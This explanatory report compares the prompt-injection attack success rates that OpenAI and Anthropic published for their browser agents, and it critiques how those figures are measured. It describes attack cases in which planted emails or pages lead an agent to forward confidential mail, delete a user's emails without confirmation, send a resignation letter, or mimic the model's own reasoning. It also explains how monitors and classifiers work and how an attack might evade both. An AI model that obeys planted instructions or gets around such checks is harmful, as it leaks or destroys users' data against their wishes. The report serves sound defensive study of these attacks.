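# What OpenAI and Anthropic reported about prompt injection in their browser and computer agents

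## Prompt injection, the agents tested, and what an attack success rate measures

In a prompt injection attack, someone plants instructions in material an AI system will read, such as a web page or an email, to make the system act against its user's wishes. These attacks matter most for browser agents, AI models that read web pages and click, type and navigate on a user's behalf. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began releasing browser agents in 2025, and both have published measurements of how often planted instructions hijack these agents.

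In November 2025, Anthropic illustrated prompt injection with an example in which a user asks Claude to read recent emails and draft replies to any meeting requests. One email looks like a vendor enquiry but also contains white text that the agent can read and the user can't see. The hidden text is an instruction to forward emails containing the word "confidential" to an outside address before drafting any replies. If the agent complies, it sends out private emails while the user waits for the drafts.

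Prompt injection exploits the way a language model takes in text, rather than a stolen password or a browser bug. The user's request and the contents of an email reach the model together, and the model has to work out which sentences are instructions to follow. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), the safety report for its first browser agent, defines prompt injection as the case where a model "mistakenly follows untrusted instructions appearing somewhere in its input". Developers train models to prioritize the user's instructions over text on a page, which makes these attacks less likely to succeed but doesn't rule them out.

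OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) compares the attack to phishing, with the AI as the target instead of a person. The comparison fits partly because the instructions can be visible. One email from Operator's testing addressed the agent by name in the subject line and told it to take a survey. The harm in OpenAI's examples ranges from an agent recommending an apartment over better ones to an agent sharing the user's bank statements while answering email that arrived overnight.

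Planted text can also mislead a chatbot with no tools, but the result is usually a bad answer. A browser agent processes far more untrusted material, since any page, advertisement or embedded document might carry an injection, and it has many more ways to act on one. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an "effectively unbounded surface area" and notes that the agent can do much of what its user can do in a browser, so a successful attack could include sending money or deleting cloud files.

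Prompt injection is more dangerous when the agent can use the user's logged-in accounts. Browsers keep websites apart, so a script on one page can't read a bank account open in another tab. An agent crosses that boundary as part of its job, because it reads one site and acts on another. Zenity Labs' *Claude in Chrome* adds that a website can't tell the agent's clicks from the user's. An attacker who can influence the agent therefore doesn't need to steal the user's credentials.

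What an injection can make an agent do depends on the product. OpenAI's Operator worked in a remote browser, where the user took over to log in. OpenAI's later browser, Atlas, had a logged-out mode for the agent, and OpenAI barred the agent from running code in the browser or downloading files. Anthropic's extension uses whatever logins the user already has. Zenity Labs found no way to turn off that access in the December 2025 version, and found that Claude could run JavaScript on the open page.

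### The agents and who could use them

OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) presented Operator as a research preview, an unfinished early version that the company released to learn how people would use it. Operator viewed the screen through screenshots and acted with a mouse and keyboard. In March 2025 OpenAI also offered the underlying model to selected developers, who could use it as a computer agent outside the browser.

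ChatGPT agent incorporated Operator that July. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025), the new agent added a text-based browser, a terminal for running code, and connectors to apps such as Gmail. Users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland got access later. BGR's *New ChatGPT Agent AI Is Now Available To Plus Users Worldwide* reported OpenAI's 24 July notice that the rollout to Plus, Pro and Team users was complete. Organisations got access in August, according to the release notes in OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* (2025).

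Anthropic put its agent inside the user's own Chrome browser, as an extension first called Claude for Chrome and later Claude in Chrome. *Piloting Claude for Chrome* announced a trial with 1,000 subscribers to Anthropic's Max plan, and the *Claude in Chrome Release Notes* (2025) record how access widened over the next four months. *Claude in Chrome is generally available* describes the general release in 2026, when Claude also began to take actions without asking for approval each time, unless the user switches this off. *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork* explains that Anthropic has since merged the extension's side panel into Claude Cowork, where it ran some of its latest injection tests.

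OpenAI released the Atlas browser worldwide on macOS, including to people on the free plan. Agent mode, which clicks and types for the user, launched the same day "in preview" for Plus, Pro and Business users only, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025). People on the free plan could browse with ChatGPT alongside the page but could not have it carry out tasks for them.

| Product | Date | Who got access |
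|---|---|---|
| Operator | 23 January 2025 | Pro users in the United States (research preview) |
| ChatGPT agent | 17 July 2025 | Pro, Plus and Team users, over about a week |
| | 8 August 2025 | Enterprise and Edu plans |
| Claude for Chrome | 26 August 2025 | 1,000 Max subscribers (pilot) |
| | 16 September 2025 | 10,000 Max subscribers |
| | 29 September 2025 | The rest of the Max waitlist |
| | 24 November 2025 | All Max subscribers (beta) |
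| | 18 December 2025 | All paid plans (beta) |
| | 2026 | All paid plans (general availability) |
| ChatGPT Atlas, the browser | 21 October 2025 | Free, Plus, Pro and Go users on macOS worldwide; Business in beta |
| ChatGPT Atlas, agent mode | 21 October 2025 | Plus, Pro and Business users (preview) |

Atlas stopped working on 9 August 2026, less than ten months after its launch, and OpenAI moved its functions into a new ChatGPT desktop app and a Chrome extension. OpenAI explained in *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* that it wanted to use what it had learned from Atlas to build a more capable browser into ChatGPT. The Next Web's *OpenAI is killing its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (2026) described the move as OpenAI consolidating its products and cutting "side quests". Engadget's *OpenAI's browser isn't dead, it just moved to the ChatGPT app* doubted that OpenAI had come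 to see Atlas as a distraction, and suggested it had decided that a browser works better as a feature than as a product.

OpenAI did not cite prompt injection as a reason for ending Atlas, and the exposure remains in its desktop app. The Next Web reported that the app's built-in browser can log into accounts and download files. OpenAI had ruled out file downloads for the Atlas agent at launch.

### What the rate counts

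An attack success rate is the number of attacks that made the agent do what the attacker wanted, divided by the number of attacks counted. Lower is better. OpenAI's figure for Operator, which it called susceptibility, is calculated the same way on a fixed set of scenarios. For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI published the percentage of attacks the model resisted, so higher is better, and subtracting the figure from 100 gives the attack success rate. The main difficulty is deciding what to count, and OpenAI and Anthropic have made different choices, sometimes even between their own posts.

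An attack success rate can depend more on the choice of attacks than on the choice of model. In the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI reported that the same model resisted nearly every synthetic attack in its text browser but only about two thirds of the attacks that tried to make it fetch private data. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) described a similar difference for GPT-5.6, with low failure rates when the attack came directly through the chat and higher ones when it came through tools and outside content.

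OpenAI tested Operator on 31 scenarios, chosen because older versions of the model had failed them at some point. Such a set is useful for checking that old vulnerabilities have been fixed, but it is almost certain to make an unprotected model look bad, and the score is weak evidence of how an agent would fare against attacks on the web. With so few scenarios, each one changes the score by about three percentage points. OpenAI also noted that not every case was an actual concern.

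A fixed set of attacks also becomes less informative over time. Developers train against the attacks they know about, so a falling success rate may eventually reflect mostly familiarity with the test. Anthropic retired its original evaluation in 2026, once no attack in it succeeded against its newest models, and replaced it with stronger attacks from professional red-teamers, who attack systems to find their weaknesses. An adaptive attacker instead changes its attempts in response to what the defence stops. Anthropic's November 2025 figures came from an automated attacker of this kind, with 100 attempts in each test environment. A low success rate against an adaptive attacker is better evidence than the same rate on a fixed set, though it still depends on how good the attacker is.

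The number of tries matters because an attacker needs only one to work. Suppose each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of n tries succeeds is then 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At 10% per try, the chance of at least one success in ten tries is about 65%. At 1% per try, it is about 63% over a hundred tries. Anthropic wrote in November 2025 that a 1% rate "still represents meaningful risk", and this arithmetic is one way to see why.

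Real tries are not independent, though, so the chance of at least one success in ten can be higher or lower than 65%. Suppose the 10% is an average over ten test inboxes, and the agent always falls for the attack in one of them and never in the other nine. Ten tries against an inbox picked at random then have only a 10% chance of any success, because repeating the attack on the other nine never works. Defenders also react between tries. OpenAI said that after one red-teaming session it raised the share of injections caught by Operator's monitor, a separate detector running beside the agent, from 79% to 99% within a day.

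An attacker's learning has the opposite effect. The automated attacker that OpenAI built for Atlas proposes an injection, runs it against a simulated copy of the agent, and reads the agent's reasoning and actions. It then revises the injection, repeating this several times before it settles on a final version. Its tenth draft is likely to be much more dangerous than its first. It is also unclear what counts as a "try", since one final attack may follow many rehearsals. The 65% is therefore best taken as an illustration of how quickly small rates add up, not as a forecast for a particular agent.

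A published attack success rate may be the share of attacks that succeed or the share of environments where at least one attack succeeds. The share of environments is generally higher. Anthropic's November 2025 figures are per attack, even though the attacker had a hundred attempts at each environment.

An attack success rate also depends on whether it counts attacks the agent never encounters. An agent asked to answer meeting requests, for example, might not open the email containing the injection. If a tester plants 100 injections, the agent encounters 60 of them, and 6 succeed, the rate is 6% of the attacks planted or 10% of the attacks encountered. The first figure is closer to a user's overall exposure in that test, while the second better reflects how well the model resists an injection once it has read it. Anthropic uses the second. The choice made a visible difference in its 2026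 results, where Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, encountered fewer attacks than the newer models, but the largest share of those attacks succeeded. Counting every planted attack would have made Opus 4.5 look more resistant.

An attack's success also depends on whether a person is watching. Operator should ask for confirmation before it sends an email, and a user who reads the request carefully could stop the forwarding attack. Anthropic ran all the tests for its 2025 pilot in autonomous mode, where Claude skips most confirmation requests, so those rates exclude any protection an attentive user adds, which is hard to estimate. Zenity Labs warned that people tire of approving actions and switch to the permissive setting. In its own trial, the user approved a plan to summarise a page, and Claude then visited Wikipedia, which was not in the plan. Now that automatic approval is the default in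 Claude in Chrome, tests without a person supervising seem closer to normal use than they did in 2025.

Finally, an attack success rate can describe the model alone or the model with the product's safeguards. OpenAI stated that its ChatGPT agent scores measure "only the model's behavior" and leave out the monitors, confirmations and network restrictions that a real attack would also have to get past. Anthropic has usually published rates both with and without its safeguards. Between November 2025 and its 2026 post, Anthropic switched to a more capable system for grading whether an attack had succeeded and added a manual review of the successes. Anthropic says the new procedure produces fewer false positives, so some of the difference between an old rate and a new one may come from the grading.

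## What OpenAI reported, from Operator to Atlas and after

OpenAI has not promised to eliminate prompt injection, which its December 2025 post on Atlas called "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". It argues that it can make successful attacks rare and costly by combining several imperfect safeguards and repairing them quickly when a new attack appears. How strong that argument is depends on how much each safeguard stops, and on whether an attack that gets past one safeguard tends to get past the next one too.

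### Operator

OpenAI gave Operator several safeguards against prompt injections. It trained the model to resist injections and added a monitor that checked the screen and paused the agent when it detected a possible injection. The agent had to ask for confirmation before actions such as making purchases or sending emails, and it refused outright to do some tasks, such as banking transactions. On sensitive sites such as email, watch mode paused the agent whenever the user became inactive or left the page.

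OpenAI tested the model itself on its 31 scenarios. With no safeguards, the model complied with the planted instructions in 62% of them. Prompting the model with written instructions, without extra training, reduced this to 47%. The final model complied in 23%. OpenAI then reviewed the examples by hand and found only one truly concerning case left, which the monitor caught and watch mode also covered.

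The drop from 62% to 23% is about twelve scenarios out of 31, which is too many to attribute to chance, so the safeguards very probably worked on the attacks in the set. The 23% could be too high for the open web, because OpenAI picked the scenarios from its older models' failures, and attacks that have already worked are stronger than average. It could also be too low, because OpenAI knew about these attacks while it was building the defences. OpenAI also kept only scenarios that a program could grade, so the set leaves out attacks whose success takes judgment to recognise.

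Even if the 31 attacks had been a random sample, seven failures would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 11% to 40% (95% interval). In May 2025 OpenAI replaced Operator's original model, based on GPT-4o, with one based on its o3 reasoning model. OpenAI (2025) reported that the new version scored 20% on the same test. The difference from 23% amounts to one scenario, so it isn't clear that the new model was any more resistant.

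The monitor therefore mattered more than the small change in the model. OpenAI left the monitor unchanged in May and called it the "primary layer of defense". In January, OpenAI had tested it on 77 injection attempts from red-teaming sessions. It flagged 99% of the attempts (its recall), and 90% of its alarms were real (its precision). It missed one borderline attempt, which did not work on Operator. It raised false alarms on 46 of 13,704 screens from normal use, or about one in 300.

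A precision of 90% would not hold in ordinary browsing, where attacks are much rarer than they were in the test. The monitor misses 1% of attacks and flags about 336 of every 100,000 harmless screens. If one screen in 100,000 contained an injection, the monitor would raise about 340 false alarms for each attack it caught. If one screen in 1,000 did, it would raise between three and four. OpenAI did not estimate how common injections really are.

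A false alarm only pauses the task and asks the user whether to continue, so hundreds of them spread over many users may be tolerable. But a user who has dismissed several false alarms may also dismiss a real one. The 99% is the chance that the monitor flags an attack, and whether the attack then fails depends partly on the user.

OpenAI's best evidence that it can update the monitor quickly is that recall rose from 79% to 99% in one day. This also suggests that the monitor had been missing about a fifth of the attacks before the update. An attacker with a new technique would face a monitor not yet updated for it, and OpenAI can only start an update once someone has noticed the attack.

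The failure rates of the model and the monitor can be multiplied only if the two fail independently, and an attacker can write text meant to fool both. If they did fail independently, a model that obeys 23% of injections and a monitor that misses 1% would together let through only about 0.2%. OpenAI acknowledged that many of its layers rely on machine learning models, and that making such models withstand deliberate attack is an open research problem.

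Confirmations add some protection because a person makes the final decision. Across 607 tasks that OpenAI drew from its list of risky actions, Operator asked for confirmation 92% of the time when it should have. But OpenAI did not report how often Operator still asked when an injection told it not to.

### ChatGPT agent

OpenAI reported four prompt injection tests for ChatGPT agent, all run in a browser on the model without its other safeguards. Three used the visual browser, which the agent operates by looking at the page and clicking. OpenAI also ran those three on both Operator models. The table gives the share of attacks each model resisted.

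| Test | ChatGPT agent | Operator (GPT-4o) | Operator (o3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant instructions or data theft, text browser, synthetic attacks | 99.5% | not reported | not reported |
| Irrelevant instructions, visual browser, scenarios from red teaming | 95% | 82% | 89% |
| Theft of data already in the conversation, visual browser | 78% | 75% | 80% |
| Theft of data the agent must first fetch, visual browser | 67% | 58% | 75% |

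The new agent was better than either Operator model at ignoring irrelevant instructions, but worse than o3 Operator at resisting both kinds of data theft. OpenAI did not publish the number of attacks in each test, so the differences are hard to judge. A gap of two percentage points could easily be due to chance. The gap between 67% and 75% could also be due to chance if each test had 100 attacks, but probably not if each had 300.

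In the last test, a third of the attacks got the model to find and hand over private data. OpenAI expected successful injections to do more damage than before, because the agent could use more tools at once. It responded partly by limiting what a hijacked agent could reach. It turned off ChatGPT's memory so that an injection could not extract stored data, and it restricted the terminal's network access mostly to downloading images and certain datasets. Once the agent entered a sensitive site in the visual browser, watch mode stayed on for the rest of the task.

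These limits work even when no model recognises the attack, but an agent that can fill in a web form can send data out through it. To prevent that, OpenAI still relied on training, monitors and the user's attention. In OpenAI's tests, the agent asked for confirmation before nearly all financial transactions and high-stakes messages, but its overall confirmation rate was 91%, close to Operator's. OpenAI considered that figure an underestimate because of flaws in the test.

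### The automated attacker for Atlas

With Atlas, OpenAI's reporting moved from scores on fixed tests to a method for finding new attacks. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a language model to attack the browser agent. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. The attacker tries each injection on a simulated copy of the agent, then revises it using the trace, a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions.

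The trace helps a lot in long attacks. If an agent follows an injection for thirty steps and then stops, the attacker can learn from the trace where and why the agent stopped, but would learn very little from a simple "failed". OpenAI doesn't show these reasoning traces to outsiders, and it hopes this advantage will let its own attacker find weaknesses first. The company reported that its attacker could steer the agent through harmful tasks of tens or even hundreds of steps, and that the attacker found strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human red teaming or in outside reports.

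In OpenAI's example, an attacker plants an email in the user's inbox with instructions to write a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. Later, the user asks the agent to draft an out-of-office reply. While doing this, the agent finds the email, takes the instructions as genuine, and resigns on the user's behalf instead of writing the reply. OpenAI's agents are supposed to ask before they send an email, but the company did not say whether this one asked or, if it did, how the attack still succeeded.

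OpenAI used such discoveries to train new versions of the agent, concentrating on attacks that still succeeded. By the time of the post, it had released a newly trained model to all Atlas users. OpenAI also used the traces to find where to improve the monitors and the model's safety instructions, and it planned to add attacks it observed in the wild to the same process. It still asked users to keep the agent logged out where possible, check confirmation requests, and give the agent narrow tasks instead of broad control of an inbox.

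The post gives no attack success rate from before or after the update. It shows that OpenAI could find and respond to a serious attack on its own product, but not whether the retraining stopped most similar attacks or only a few. To find out, OpenAI would have had to test the old and new agents against the same attacks, including some not used in training.

### GPT-Red and the 2026 models

OpenAI published more numbers in 2026, though mostly for its models in general rather than for a browser product. The launch version of OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model of that family, resisted essentially every known attack through connected apps, while GPT-5.1 had resisted 65%. On a harder set aimed at search and function calling, Sol resisted 91% of attacks, up from 42% for GPT-5.1. OpenAI dropped both of these fixed tests two months later, in its *GPT-6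 Astra System Card* (2026), because recent models had saturated them.

The replacement was an automated attacker called GPT-Red. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) describe training it through self-play, with the attacker and a varied group of defending models learning at the same time. The attacker is rewarded when an injection succeeds, and the defender is rewarded for resisting it and finishing the user's task. As the defenders improve, old attacks stop working and the attacker has to find new ones. Training against many defenders matters because an attacker trained against only one tended to settle on a narrow set of tricks.

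The rules keep the attacks fairly realistic. GPT-Red can change a single tool response, such as one search result, or a few unprivileged files, and it gets no reward if it alters anything else. Some of the training involves browsing. In the text version, GPT-Red edits one website's text before the agent reads it. In a version modelled on agents like the one in Atlas, the agent works from screenshots, and GPT-Red can alter only part of the page, such as an advertisement or a comment. Wallace and colleagues note that GPT-Red has had less training on images than on text, so a low attack success rate is weaker evidence that an agent resists prompt injection when it reads the screen.

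GPT-Red seems to be a strong attacker all the same. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), reports that GPT-Red broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios in a copy of a public red-teaming competition, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still think of kinds of attack that GPT-Red misses. GPT-Red also practised on a simulation of an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office, then got the live agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents.

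One of GPT-Red's techniques is to write text that looks like the defending model's own reasoning. When the model reads a search result containing this text, it treats the text as a conclusion it has already reached and acts on it. OpenAI reports that direct attacks of this type succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, which was trained on GPT-Red's attacks.

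In August 2026 OpenAI added GPT-Red results to the GPT-5.6 card. Direct injections come from the user in the chat, while indirect ones arrive through a tool or outside content, as they do for a browser agent. Sol failed on about 0.05% of the direct attacks and 3.77% of the indirect ones. TechRepublic gave slightly lower indirect rates for the two cheaper models, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna. GPT-6 Astra, released that September, did better still:

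| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Does it concern browsing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red, direct injections, success per attempt | 0.05% | 0.01% | No |
| GPT-Red, indirect injections, success per attempt | 3.77% | 0.21% | Not specifically; attacks arrive through tools |
| Gray Swan attacks, at least one success in 15 attempts | 27.0% | 8.5% | Partly; includes computer use |
| Planted message board, share of runs in which the model followed the instructions | 52% | 0% | Yes, in a simulated browser |

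OpenAI calculated the 3.77% by dividing successful attacks by all of GPT-Red's queries to the model, so unsuccessful drafts lower the rate. The share of scenarios that GPT-Red eventually broke could be much higher. But the test leaves out monitors and other product safeguards, which a real attacker would also have to beat.

Wallace and colleagues also tested GPT-5.6 on material they had kept out of its training, including the stronger half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and all coding-agent tasks. The model's resistance on these tests ranged from just over 50% to 89%. Some of the failures were grading errors, and the researchers had deliberately chosen hard cases. But real attackers also prefer their strongest attacks, and these results are much less reassuring than the 3.77% figure. Wallace and colleagues write that robustness "remains far from solved". OpenAI reports a better result for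 GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored above 97% on several tests of attacks in developer tools and browsing.

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems against attack, provides a useful check on the GPT-Red results because its test used 1,810 attacks from its public competitions rather than from GPT-Red. Between Sol and Astra, GPT-Red's indirect success rate fell about eighteenfold, while the Gray Swan rate fell only about threefold. The two tests count success differently, which may explain part of the gap. But OpenAI also trained Astra with the GPT-Red method, so Astra probably improved most against that kind of attacker. The Gray Swan comparison may also overstate Astra's improvement, since OpenAI says Astra's safeguards were on but doesn't say whether Sol's were.

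The message-board test is the closest of the four to a browser agent's work. The agent has a browsing task but no internet connection, and can reach only a simulated message board stored in the browser. Posts there encourage it to disclose private information or approve illicit access. Astra interacted with the board in 27% of runs, compared with 84% for Sol. Astra never followed the posts' instructions, while Sol's failure rate was 52%. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke bad behaviour, so Sol's rate does not show how often it would fail in normal use. Astra's result covers only one type of trap.

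OpenAI also measured how much confirmations help, using simulated workplace applications with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions. Giving Sol a policy on when to stop and ask the user cut its rate of unauthorized transactions from 38.0% to 7.4%. Its rate of data exfiltration, or sending private data somewhere it shouldn't go, fell less, from 14.1% to 8.8%. Astra's exfiltration rate did not fall, at 4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it. Confirmations may prevent unauthorized purchases better than leaks because a purchase has an obvious last step at which to ask the user, and a leak often doesn't.

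### Lockdown Mode

For users who want more protection, OpenAI offers Lockdown Mode, a ChatGPT setting that switches off live browsing and agent mode. Brinsa (2026), in *ChatGPT Locked the Doors and Left a Window Open*, explains that this gives malicious instructions fewer ways to send sensitive information out of a conversation. The protection doesn't depend on a model spotting the attack. It helps people who can do without the browser agent, but it doesn't make the agent itself safer.

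In November 2026, The Hacker News described a flaw in ChatGPT's HTML preview that let crafted content extract chat data despite Lockdown Mode (*Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction*, 2026). OpenAI had fixed the flaw on 18 September, according to Duggan's *Check Point Bypassed ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode With a Popup* (2026).

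## What Anthropic reported about Claude for Chrome

Anthropic published success rates for prompt injection attacks on its browser agent on the day it announced the pilot, and it has since cited better defences as a reason to widen access. It justified releasing an agent with known weaknesses partly by arguing that browser agents were coming anyway. It also argued that internal tests can't reproduce users' real requests, the sites they visit or the attacks they encounter, so a small group of trusted users would help it learn which protections worked. When it opened the extension to more users in November 2025, Anthropic wrote that it was sharing its results "to demonstrate progress, not to claim the problem is solved".

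The rates fell substantially between August 2025 and September 2026, but a model that had seemed well protected on Anthropic's original test did about twelve times worse on the replacement.

### The August 2025 pilot

Before the pilot, Anthropic ran 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios. Attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without its new safeguards and 11.2% of the time with them. That is a drop from roughly 29 of the 123 cases to 14, which is probably too large to be due to chance. The 23.6% figure may already reflect some earlier safeguards, because the caption on Anthropic's chart mentions "previous safety mitigations". The 11.2% rate was lower than the rate for Claude's existing computer agent, which saw the user's screen but had no browser interface.

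One successful attack was an email that looked like a message from the user's employer. It asked for emails to be deleted for "mailbox hygiene" and claimed no further confirmation was needed. While processing the inbox, Claude deleted the user's emails without asking, as if the security team had requested it. With the new safeguards, Claude identified the message as probable phishing and did not act on it.

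Users could grant or revoke Claude's access to each website, and Anthropic blocked some categories of site entirely, including financial services, adult content and pirated content. These limits work even if Claude follows an attacker's instructions, but they don't protect a mailbox that the user has allowed Claude to open. To reduce that risk, Anthropic relied partly on the system prompt, which is the set of standing instructions Claude receives before the user's request. Anthropic revised it to cover sensitive data and actions. It had also begun to build and test classifiers that look for suspicious instructions and unusual requests for data.

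By default, Claude also asked for confirmation before high-risk actions such as publishing, purchasing or sharing personal data. The 11.2% attack success rate comes from autonomous mode, so it doesn't measure this default setting. Critics such as the developer Simon Willison still thought that rate was far too high.

Anthropic also tested four types of browser-specific attack, including malicious form fields hidden in a page's code and instructions in the web address or tab title, which an agent reads but a person may never notice. The new safeguards cut the success rate on this "challenge" set from 35.7% to 0%. Anthropic didn't publish the number of attacks, but five successes out of 14 would give 35.7%. If the set was that small, a result of zero would still be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 20%.

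### The adaptive attacker of November 2025

Three months later, Anthropic tested the extension with its adaptive attacker, a "Best-of-N" program that tries and combines many injection techniques already known to work. Anthropic ran it against four models without safeguards, with the safeguards from the original launch, and with improved ones. The table gives the share of encountered attacks that succeeded.

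| Model | Model only | Launch safeguards | Improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

The launch safeguards look much weaker in the November test than they did in August. They cut Sonnet 4's rate by less than a quarter and Opus 4.5's by about a twentieth, compared with more than half in August. The two tests aren't strictly comparable. The August test used a fixed list of cases, while the November attacker could keep trying and combine techniques. The August baseline may also have included older safeguards, and Anthropic didn't say whether its August rates left out attacks that Claude never encountered. Still, a likely explanation is that the launch safeguards suited the attacks Anthropic had been studying when it built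 them.

Anthropic's classifiers scanned all untrusted content for commands in hidden text, manipulated images and deceptive buttons or menus, and changed how Claude behaved when they found one. Anthropic had improved both the detection and the response. It also trained Claude through reinforcement learning, rewarding it for identifying an injection in a simulated web page and refusing to comply. Opus 4.5 was more resistant than the older models even without safeguards, but most of the fall in its attack success rate, from 8.0% to 1.4%, came from the improved classifiers and response.

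Each figure in the table is based on about 2,200 to 3,200 attempts, so between 30 and 45 attacks got through Opus 4.5's improved safeguards. Those attacks could all have succeeded in one badly defended environment, or they could have been spread across nearly every environment in the test. The second would be much worse for users, because a patient attacker could then expect to succeed almost anywhere.

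### Harder attacks in 2026

When Anthropic retired its old test in 2026, Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 all scored 0% on it, even with the extra detectors turned off. Anthropic ran these models in Claude Cowork's harness, the software that gives the model its tools and instructions.

Anthropic's May 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8 describes the replacement. Professional red-teamers looked for new attacks in more complex web environments, adapting their attempts to what worked against Opus 4.7. Anthropic then picked 129 environments, kept them out of its models' training, and ran ten attempts in each. A program inside each environment checked whether each attack had succeeded.

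With no safeguards, 31.5% of attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8, and at least one attempt succeeded in 62.8% of the environments. Safeguards reduced these figures to 0.5% and 3.9%. If every attempt had an independent 31.5% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would have succeeded in about 98% of the environments. The actual figure of 62.8% is lower because some attacks worked repeatedly and others never did. Anthropic cautioned that attacks developed against Opus 4.7 may miss weaknesses specific to Opus 4.8.

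Anthropic's current safeguards check the agent's work at two points. When Claude reads a page or opens an email, the content comes back as the result of a tool call, and a probe examines that result before Claude acts on it. Probes are small detectors trained on the model's internal activity, so they can use how the model represents a text as well as the text itself. If a probe detects a likely attack, Claude receives a warning to treat the content with suspicion and to check with the user if necessary.

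The second check is a classifier that compares Claude's next action, such as opening a new site or entering text into a page, with the user's original request. It blocks the action if the two don't match. In the mailbox attack, a probe might flag the email, and the classifier could block the deletions if the user had only asked for replies. But if the user had asked Claude to tidy the inbox, deleting emails would appear to fit the request, and the classifier would have less evidence of a mismatch.

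Anthropic calls the combination auto mode and argues that an attack must defeat both layers independently to succeed. The layers examine different things, which should make attacks harder. But as with OpenAI's model and monitor, an attacker can try to get past both at once, in this case with text that looks harmless and leads to an action close to what the user wanted.

Anthropic published results on these environments in several system cards. The newest results in the table come from its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, which used 110 environments instead of 129. All the figures are shares of attempts, measured with thinking turned on, so the model reasons before it acts.

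| Model | Date of results | Environments | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | May | 129 | 31.5% | 0.5% |
| Mythos 5 | June | 129 | 29.7% | 6.5%, then 0% after an update |
| Opus 5 | July | 129 | 3.70% | 0% |
| Sonnet 5 | July | 129 | 0.93% | 0% |
| Fable 5 | September | 110 | 6.04% | 0.09% |
| Fable 5.1 | September | 110 | 2.64% | 0% |

Anthropic made the June update after finding that the safeguards then in its products left Mythos 5 at 6.5%, a much worse result than Opus 4.8's. With the stronger safeguards it then developed, no attack succeeded in any of the 129 environments. Because Anthropic made the update in response to failures in those same environments, the 0% is better evidence that the update fixed those failures than that it would stop new attacks. Even if the environments had been a random sample of attacks on the web, zero failures in 129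 would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 2%.

### Opus 4.5 on the old and new tests

When Anthropic made Claude in Chrome generally available, it also ran the older Opus 4.5 on the harder test. Anthropic reported that attacks succeeded 17.6% of the time against the model alone and 16.7% with the best safeguards available in November 2025. For Opus 5, the rate was 3.8% alone and 0% with current safeguards. Attacks on Fable 5 with current safeguards succeeded 0.3% of the time, and Anthropic checked by hand that these were all in low-severity scenarios.

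The attack success rate for Opus 4.5 with the November safeguards rose from 1.4% on the November test to 16.7% on the next, harder test. Without the safeguards, the rate about doubled, from 8.0% to 17.6%. The larger change was in the safeguards, which stopped more than 80% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded on the November test but about 5% on the harder one.

Several things changed between the tests:

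| | November 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | An automated attacker combining known techniques | Stronger attacks from professional red-teamers |
| Harness | The Chrome extension | Claude Cowork |
| Thinking | Off | On |
| Grading | A grading model that is no longer available | A more capable system, plus manual review of successes |

Anthropic didn't test these changes one at a time, so it's unclear exactly how much each contributed. Thinking may account for some of the rise. Opus 4.8 did worse with thinking on (31.5%) than off (17.8%), and Opus 4.5 could have the same weakness. The new grading probably doesn't explain the rise, because fewer false positives should lower the measured rate. The new attacks seem the most likely cause, especially of the sharp drop in what the safeguards stopped, since a detector that has learned to spot familiar techniques may do little against an attack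 that a professional has just invented.

The 1.4% figure is therefore a poor guide to how Opus 4.5 would have fared against a skilled attacker in late 2025. The model and its safeguards already had the same weaknesses, but Anthropic's test didn't include the attacks that would have exposed them.

The same could be true of the current 0%, but there are reasons to expect it to hold up better. Auto mode stopped every attack against Mythos 5, even though almost 30% of them succeeded without it, so the result doesn't depend on having a very resistant model. The action classifier also checks what the agent does against what the user asked for, so it may catch attacks with unfamiliar wording. But the attacks date from the time of Opus 4.7, and attackers will adapt to auto mode once they have studied it. A new round of professional red teaming against the complete system, with auto mode on, would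 be a much better test.

### Fallback models and stronger attackers

In its September results, Anthropic found that 21 of the 29 successful attacks on Fable 5.1 came after a separate cybersecurity or biology classifier had passed the session to an older model. Better prompt injection training for Fable wouldn't fix this problem. Of those 21 attacks, 20 were against Opus 4.8, which took over in only 11% of attempts. By this count, attacks succeeded in roughly 17% of the attempts that Opus 4.8 took over, compared with about 1% of those that Fable 5.1 handled itself.

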